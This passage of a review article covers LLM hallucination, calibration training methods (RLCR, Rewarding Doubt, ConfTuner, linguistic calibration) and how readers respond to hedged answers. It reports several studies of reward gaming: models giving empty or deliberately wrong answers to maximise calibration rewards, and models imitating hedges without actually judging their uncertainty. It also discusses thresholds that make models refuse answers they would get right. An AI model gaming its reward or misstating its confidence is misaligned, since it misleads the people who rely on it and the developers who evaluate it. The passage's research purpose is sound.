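| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
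|---|---|---|
| Right | 59%* | 68% |
| Wrong | 5%* | 22%* |
| Declined or partially right | 37%* | 10%* |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69%* |

Excluding partial answers, about 93% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were right, compared with about 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. Which model is better depends on how much an error matters. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher when k is below about 0.54, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when k is above that. Someone who will check every answer anyway may prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it gives more right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer errors, so it should probably be preferred by anyone who will act on the answers unchecked.

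Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was at most 46, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and must have declined or only partly answered about half or more. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-highest net score, at 48. Its accuracy was at most 66%, so it answered at most about 18% of the questions wrong.

These error rates do not apply to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were hard for leading models, gave the models no access to search, and told them that declining to answer was better than answering wrongly. Users rarely give that instruction, and a model may decline less often without it.

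The company's overall Intelligence Index scores refusals in yet another way, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore score 5 of the 15 points, while Claude Fable 5.1, which answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly, scores about 8.4.

A model can make fewer errors without giving fewer right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) used the earlier version of the test and measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 45%. In early November, no OpenAI model was among the top three on any of the three measures. Later that month, Google released Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI announced new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2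 Astra and Sol*, so the rankings may have changed.

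## Training models to state a confidence or to abstain

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so training models to do well on these tests also trains them to guess. Researchers have tried to remove this incentive with rewards that score a model higher for declining a doubtful question, or for answering it with an accurate probability, than for guessing.

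### Why models keep guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues set out this argument in the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. They trace false statements to pretraining, which produces errors even if the training text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

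Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's grading methods discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. If two models have the same knowledge and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses will score higher on nearly all of these tests. Adding a separate test for hallucination does little to change developers' incentives, because guessing still raises scores on nearly all the others.

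The paper doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to these incentives, and Santosh Vempala, one of its authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. More direct evidence comes from training in which the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a standard way to teach models to reason. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Afterwards, the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, and its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). On six other sets of questions, its average calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

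The experiment gives less support to the idea that such rewards make false answers more common. Damani and colleagues state in their abstract that this often happens outside the area of training. In the experiment, the reward made the model surer of its answers, but its accuracy on the six other datasets averaged 53.3% before training and 53.9% after it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much an error costs. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

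p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t, so answering beats declining exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to a guess that is 60% likely to be right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the penalty used in AA-Omniscience's net score.

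Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to established tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, and to state the threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains will outscore one that rarely does only if the penalty is high. If the threshold is stated, the same model can do best at every penalty by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. Testers can check whether it does so by comparing its right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

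A penalty for wrong answers would change which questions Model B from the previous section should answer. The model had a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50. If it answers everything, it gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.75, it should answer only the first 50, giving 45 right answers and five wrong ones. It avoids 35 false statements and loses 15 correct answers, with no change in its knowledge. An overconfident model that put its chances at 80% on the second group would still answer everything, so the penalty works only if the model can estimate its chances well.

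The scheme fits short questions best. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, so it treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one full of fabrications. They acknowledge that it would be natural to consider how many errors an answer contains.

Developers can also train a model with this kind of rule. Several research groups in 2025 proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward λ for abstaining. This creates the same incentive as Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = λ, since subtracting λ from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − λ gives the rewards in their rule.

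Damani and colleagues trained a model with λ set to 0.5. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1% and its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. They told their model never to abstain during this test so that they could compare its stated confidence with that of other models. The result therefore doesn't show how many false answers abstention would have prevented. They also suggest that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions and never learn to solve them.

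### From target percentages to scoring rules

A model that abstains below a fixed confidence threshold makes the same decision for every user, although some would like to see a 60% guess and others would not. A stated probability lets each user decide. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Stephanie Lin worked with Hilton and Evans, whose proposals the first section describes, to train GPT-3 on examples that paired its answers with a confidence figure.

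Such examples need a confidence figure for the model to imitate, but nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer is right. Lin and colleagues used the model's average accuracy on similar questions. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives every question in a group the same target, even if some are much harder than others.

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best average score by stating its actual chance of being right. Developers therefore only have to check whether each answer was right, and don't need to supply a target confidence.

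### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

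p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p, and it lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest reward for a given answer, p², by stating p. Because p² increases with p, the answer most likely to be right also brings the highest reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, and only 0.20 if it states 100%. For an answer with a 30% chance, the reward is at most 0.09.

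This reward is related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose the threshold t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t. Suppose the points at each threshold are also multiplied by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The average over all thresholds is then q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the RLCR reward in each case. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for any threshold a user might choose.

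Under RLCR itself, however, abstaining is never better than answering. An answer with a 5% chance of being right still has a positive expected reward of 0.0025, so the model should give it and state very low confidence.

### Why the penalty needs a limit

The reward has to include a point for correctness. Without it, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is −p(1 − p), and a model can reach the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on calibration alone, it learned to do this with empty or trivial answers, reaching perfect calibration with zero accuracy.

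The form of the scoring rule matters too. In RLCR, the calibration penalty can't exceed 1, so the point for a right answer is enough to keep the model trying. The logarithmic rule is another proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no limit. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Combined with a point for correctness, it gives a model that states its true chance an expected reward of

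p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.2, this is about −0.30. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

Giving more weight to correctness shrinks the problem but can't remove it. If a right answer earned 10 points instead of 1, deliberate errors would raise the expected score only when the best answer had less than roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. A developer could probably accept that, so the lack of a limit is a more serious objection in theory than in practice.

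Damani and colleagues tested the two rules with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to predict the next draw or decline by answering −1 with zero confidence. It soon declined nearly every time with the logarithmic rule, but with the rule used in RLCR it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of only 0.02.

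The logarithmic rule did not cause such a collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for RLCR. The model learned to be wrong on purpose in the guessing game but not on HotpotQA, perhaps because the game offered an obvious way to do so.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training only the model's stated confidence, not its answers, so the training does not encourage bad answers. The model first answers a question and then, in a separate step, states a confidence from 0 to 10, which is rewarded using the logarithmic rule. The researchers treat 0 as 0.1% and 10 as 99.9% because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

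The researchers compare choosing a confidence level to placing a bet. Stating 10 instead of 9 adds about 0.10 to the reward, before rescaling, if the answer is right and subtracts about 4.6 if it is wrong. Stating 10 therefore raises the expected reward only if the answer has more than about a 98% chance of being right.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Before training, the model mostly stated confidences of 8 or more. Afterwards it used a much wider range, its calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Comparing ten sampled answers to each question gave a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82, but this method has to generate all ten answers every time someone asks a question. Training took seven days on one graphics processor, and the trained model needs only a few extra tokens to state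 its confidence.

ConfTuner reaches a similar goal without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every figure it might write. If wᵢ is the probability of writing i%, then

loss = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

where the sum runs from 0 to 100. If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 40%, the loss is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.16, or 0.485. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right. Because the loss takes account of all possible figures at once, training requires only one answer per question. The researchers needed just 2,000 HotpotQA questions and four minutes on four graphics processors.

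### Whether false answers became rarer

The table shows the share of wrong answers and the quality of the stated confidence. Each cell gives the figure without confidence training, then with it. The figure without it comes from the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards for RLCR, and from the original model for the other two methods.

| Method and model | Test | Wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
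| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 37.0%, 37.9% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Six other tests | 46.1%, 43.8% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 36.9%, 36.9% | 0.35, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B | QAMPARI (lists) | 74.5%, 75.2% | 0.53, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.69 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 63.8%, 66.8% | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.74 |
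| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 71.0%, 71.4% | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.69, 0.72 |

The models' estimates of how likely they were to be right became much more accurate, but the models mostly gave as many wrong answers as before. The two sets of HotpotQA results aren't directly comparable, because Damani and colleagues supplied passages that contained the answers, while the ConfTuner prompts contained only the question.

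The only clear fall in wrong answers was on the six other tests, and it came mainly from two mathematics tests. On one, right-or-wrong training had lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 38.6%, while the RLCR model got 45.4%, so RLCR mostly avoided the damage done by the other reward. On the other, a test of school mathematics, the RLCR model was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards and 73.5% for the untrained model. Guo and colleagues' 2026 model, discussed in the previous section, followed the usual pattern of becoming much better calibrated but giving almost as many wrong answers as before.

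The difference is especially clear on SimpleQA, one of the six tests, where both of Damani and colleagues' models got about 88% of the questions wrong. Annick Bricaud received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. When asked who had received it, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", wrote in its analysis that he was not well known in oceanography, and gave the answer 25% confidence.

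The second reply may be more truthful by Evans's definition, because it doesn't flatly assert the name. But the user still receives a wrong name, and someone who copies it without the percentage passes on a falsehood. The RLCR model also had a calibration error of 0.34 on SimpleQA, mostly because its stated confidence was too high.

Acting on these labels can reduce false answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o revise the 100 to 400 answers in which a model had least confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when a ConfTuner model chose the answers to revise than when the original Llama model chose the same number.

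Damani and colleagues improved accuracy without a second model. They had the RLCR model answer each question several times, weighted each answer by its stated confidence, and chose the answer with the highest total. This worked better than counting every vote equally.

### When training costs accuracy

Training a model to judge its answers can make the answers worse. Across five tests, ConfTuner lowered average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.6 points for each of two other models. Li and colleagues also retrained Llama with LACIE, an earlier method that rewards a model according to how a simulated listener interprets its confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 36.2% to 18.5%. Rewarding Doubt left accuracy on TriviaQA unchanged, perhaps because its reward applied only to the confidence figures.

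In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics. To improve the written analyses, they first had one model imitate 500 examples by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This model had the best calibration, but its accuracy on five tests outside mathematics averaged 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for a model trained with RLCR alone. It often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so the model had lost little of its knowledge.

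The written analysis also makes RLCR replies longer, averaging 249 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 113 without it. Leaving out the analysis raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write the same kind of analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than from having the model reflect on its uncertainty.

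### Whether the confidence carries over to new questions

A useful assistant's confidence has to be accurate on questions unlike those in its training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their trivia-trained model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. Training reduced calibration error from 0.45 to 0.11 on MedQA, but on CommonsenseQA the error went from 0.28 to 0.29. AUROC rose on both tests, from 0.51 to 0.66 on MedQA and from 0.54 to 0.64 on CommonsenseQA.

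RLCR had a similar problem on CommonsenseQA. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards always stated very high confidence, but because it got 91% of the questions right, its calibration error was only 0.09. The RLCR model was right just as often but had a calibration error of 0.30, so it must usually have stated too little confidence. Its AUROC was still higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.50 for the other model. Jenane and colleagues' Brier reward had a similar effect on mathematics, as the previous section describes.

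In these cases, the model had learned something general about which of its answers were doubtful, but its percentages still reflected the difficulty of the training questions. Platt scaling could correct this if the developer had some questions of the new kind with known answers. Without that correction, a confidence threshold can cause too many refusals. If the RLCR model withheld every answer below 75% confidence on CommonsenseQA, it would probably decline many questions that it would have answered correctly.

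The choice of training questions matters for the same reason. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.04 when Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, but 0.23 when they trained it on school mathematics.

Training the model itself seems to carry over to unfamiliar tests better than training a separate detector to judge its answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small network to predict from Llama's internal activity whether an answer was right. It was slightly better calibrated than Rewarding Doubt on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.21 on MedQA and 0.48 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues' best separate classifier had an average error of 0.24 on the six unfamiliar tests, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21.

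A model's confidence figures can also contradict one another. If only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities of the answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, though less so than for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. A user who asked twice could therefore get two incompatible answers, both with high confidence.

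All the trained models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants are thought to have. The benefit also varied between models. With RLCR, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

### The need for known answers

RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner all require a way to judge whether each training answer is right, so the researchers used trivia, short-answer reading questions and mathematics. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only training problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic checking could make training unstable.

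A model trained in this way learns to predict the checker's verdict, which isn't always right. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. When asked the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the checker would count this as wrong. Low confidence can therefore reflect uncertainty about the expected wording as well as about the fact.

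Rewards based on how much a model's repeated answers vary, such as the one Jenane and colleagues tested, reduce the need for an answer key. A developer still needs some known answers to convert that variation into a probability, but could then train on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

Like other consistency checks, this method would assign a high target confidence to a misconception the model always repeats. Training against known answers can correct this, because it penalizes the model whenever it is confidently wrong.

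Either kind of reward is harder to apply to a biography or a medical explanation. A single confidence figure for the whole answer doesn't tell the reader which claims to doubt, and a developer who wanted a figure for each claim would have to check every one. The closest test among these experiments is QAMPARI, where each question has several answers and the model gives a confidence for each. Rewarding Doubt cut the calibration error there from 0.53 to 0.08, but about three quarters of the answers the model listed were wrong. The items were also still short and had reference answers.

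## Uncertainty inside long answers and what readers do with it

If a model writes "90%" under a biography with 30 claims, it may mean that about 27 of them are true, or that there is a 90% chance that all 30 are. Neither reading shows where the doubtful claims are, so researchers have tried to get models to mark doubt next to the claims it applies to.

### Splitting, estimating and rewriting

Suppose a model writes about an imaginary scientist: "Marta Kolar was a chemist. She was born in Brno in 1931." Marking doubt in this text takes three steps:

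- **Split.** The text contains three atomic claims: her profession, her birthplace and her year of birth.
- **Estimate.** The developer samples 20 more answers about her. All 20 call her a chemist, 18 agree on Brno and ten agree on 1931, which gives confidences of 100%, 90% and 50%.
- **Rewrite.** The new text reads "Marta Kolar was a chemist. She was very probably born in Brno, perhaps in 1931."

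As with other consistency checks, a wrong birthplace gets a confidence of 100% if the model always repeats it. The rewriting step also relies on readers understanding "perhaps" roughly as the developer intended.

### Matching the wording to the model's own confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score such texts. They define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would give it, judging only from the wording. An answer's score is then

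faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average runs over all its claims, and confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Stating all three claims about Kolar flatly leaves gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, for a score of 0.80. Putting "probably" before each one, if readers take that to mean 70%, gives 0.77. Only wording that matches each confidence scores 1.

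This standard, called faithful uncertainty, differs from calibration because it compares a model's wording with the consistency of its own answers rather than with the facts. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is faithful if it does so without hedging, even though the answer is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and writes "60%" next to every answer is calibrated, but it is unfaithful if it always repeats some of those answers and keeps changing others. Faithful uncertainty is a form of honesty in Evans's sense. It should still prevent many negligent falsehoods, since a model can check whether its own answers disagree, which is a sign that it may be wrong.

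Models did badly by this standard in 2024. Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short factual questions, sampling 20 extra answers to each. They averaged the scores over all levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none hedged. Instructions to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and asserted ones that varied between samples. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Dennis Ulmer and colleagues that models still favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

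### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to do better. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, with a confidence figure after every sentence. The researchers estimate its actual confidence in each sentence from repeated samples and calculate F, the share of sentences whose stated figure comes close. They also ask the model to predict this share. If its prediction is G, then

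Z = 1 − (G − F)²

Training reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average for that question. When an answer is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the part of that margin due to faithfulness by 1 + Z. If eight of an answer's ten sentences have faithful figures, a prediction of 80% doubles that part, while a prediction of 30% multiplies it by 1.75. The reward also covers correctness, calibration against the facts and format.

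Afterwards, another model turns the figures into hedges, so a developer can change the style without repeating the training.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about people, places and works, and tested the models on ten question sets, including mathematics. The table uses their revised version of the faithfulness score, so its figures aren't comparable with those from 2024. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, ran with a prompt designed to make them hedge faithfully.

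| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same rewards, no self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same rewards, no self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | With self-prediction | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt only | 0.61 | 69% |
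| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt only | 0.70 | 78% |

The abstract's claim that self-prediction improves results by up to 63% is based on Qwen. For Llama, the improvement was about 9%. Llama also gave more correct answers after training, with or without self-prediction, probably because the reward included correctness. The trained Llama was still wrong on 59% of the questions, so most of the benefit came from the labels.

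When Liu and colleagues picked the training questions at random, Qwen's faithfulness rose to 0.76 but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. They avoided this drop in accuracy by having the model rate how well it had hedged its answers to many questions, then training on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings.

### The case for hedging instead of abstaining

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers should make faithful uncertainty a goal alongside accuracy. They believe models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. In published tests, AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85.

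At that level, a model that abstains when unsure also withholds many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers if its AUROC is 0.71, and about 28% if it is 0.85. The loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. A model that hedges can still give all those answers. The paper therefore proposes counting an error as a hallucination only if the model states it with confidence.

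In the paper, Yona and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that work on hedging will slow down work on improving models' knowledge. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to improve knowledge and that the two goals complement each other. The second is that models may hold a hidden representation of truth that better tools could read. They doubt that one such signal covers every rare fact, and note that signals of the model's confidence are already available. If the critics are right, abstaining will have fewer drawbacks and the argument for hedging will be weaker. The third objection, that users prefer confident answers, depends on how readers behave.

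Like Hilton's target, the redefinition lets a developer score better just by adding hedges, which help only readers who heed them. The paper also warns that a model may learn to imitate expressions of doubt without judging how likely its answer is to be wrong, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure.

### Scoring an answer by what its reader predicts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) make readers' forecasts part of the training. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For instance, a doctor who reads a model's case notes should be 60% confident in diagnoses that are right 60% of the time.

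The researchers started with trivia questions and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its subject. Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs for each request, and a stronger model summarised them in one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the stronger model would express that split in numbers or words. The researchers trained Llama to imitate these summaries.

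Reinforcement learning followed. For each new paragraph, one model playing the reader listed the possible answers to the original trivia question, and another gave each a probability based only on the paragraph. The reward was essentially

reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the right answer)

with penalties if the probabilities didn't add up to 1 or the writing drifted too far from its starting style. If a paragraph leads the reader to give the right answer 30%, it earns −1.2. If the reader gives it only 1%, because the paragraph confidently asserted something else, it earns −4.6.

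This is the logarithmic rule again, but here it doesn't encourage deliberate errors, because a paragraph gets a high reward only if it leads the reader towards the right answer.

Band and colleagues compared their linguistically calibrated model with a Llama model trained on the same questions to include the right answer, without confidence statements. Readers of the linguistically calibrated paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts and were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on trivia, science and biomedical questions. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to people who depend on the model. Readers of GPT-4's paragraphs were right far more often than readers of the linguistically calibrated ones, but their forecasts were about equally well calibrated.

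Training tested each paragraph with one question, so the model could have learned to hedge only the most obvious fact. Band and colleagues therefore also had the model write biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. The individual claims in these biographies were better calibrated and more often true than those of the model trained for factuality.

Part of that gain came from vagueness, as the researchers acknowledge. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, the model gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. It was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", which implies that he was born in one of the two and would mislead readers if he was born elsewhere. The claim it called certain, that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, is so vague that hardly anyone could check it.

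### Leaving the doubtful detail out

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a different kind of hedge. GPT-4o split a model's answers into atomic claims, checked each against outside sources, rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of ignorance, and reassembled the text. For example, "was born on August 15, 1974" became "I am not sure when [she] was born". The model first learned to imitate the revised answers, then to prefer them to versions in which GPT-4o had hedged the true claims and left the false ones unhedged.

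The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Mistral-7B before and after training. LongFact covers 38 topics, and WildHallu covers subjects that people had asked chatbots about.

| Test | True claims | False claims | Admissions of doubt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7, 12.3 | 27.9, 6.5 | 6.3 |
| WildHallu | 20.8, 18.9 | 8.3, 3.5 | 4.5 |
| LongFact | 28.4, 21.8 | 4.6, 2.1 | 5.4 |

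For biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the model made about four fewer false claims for every true one it lost. On LongFact, it lost more than two true claims for each false one it avoided. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method largely preserves the information in the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of 23% of the true claims on LongFact.

On LongFact, only 54.6% of the trained model's expressions of doubt concerned facts it got wrong when asked directly, compared with 80.7% for biographies, so it probably hedged many things it knew. For biographies, instructing the original model to express uncertainty helped much less than training did, leaving 22.3 false claims in each. The instructed model tended to give broad disclaimers about a person's early life, while the trained model named the missing detail, often a date.

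Hedging in this way is closer to abstaining on one claim than to stating a probability, as Band and colleagues' model does. It makes false statements rarer, but it also leaves out guesses that might have been right. "Perhaps in 1931" is more helpful than "I am not sure when" to a reader who wants to look up Kolar's birth, but the second wording is safer for someone who will copy the text without checking.

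Training examples also have to fit the model. When Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model on examples made from Mistral's mistakes, it left 5.9 false claims per biography instead of 4.8. Yona and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem. Fixed examples teach a model to doubt particular facts, but the facts it should doubt change during training.

### How people read confidence

All these methods rely on readers responding sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

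People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Their estimates also did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

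In a second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People trusted the answer more with each step up in confidence and each step up in length, which ranged from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The longer explanations didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The length of an answer can therefore counteract a hedge by raising trust.

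Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. People usually lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They had no sources to consult, so the experiment can't show what effect a hedge has when it prompts someone to look up a fact.

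How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on how it words its uncertainty. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, though the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that. If hedged answers are right about a third of the time, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests of chat models, readers who almost never rely on them discard many correct answers.

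Whether a model expresses doubt in the first person may matter too. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports this result and adapts the study's method to examine where in an answer the doubt should appear.

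In one study, 192 people received eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could follow links and search the web before deciding. A quarter saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw it as one number for the whole answer, a number for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words according to their probability.

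| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8%* | 24.7%* | 64.6% |
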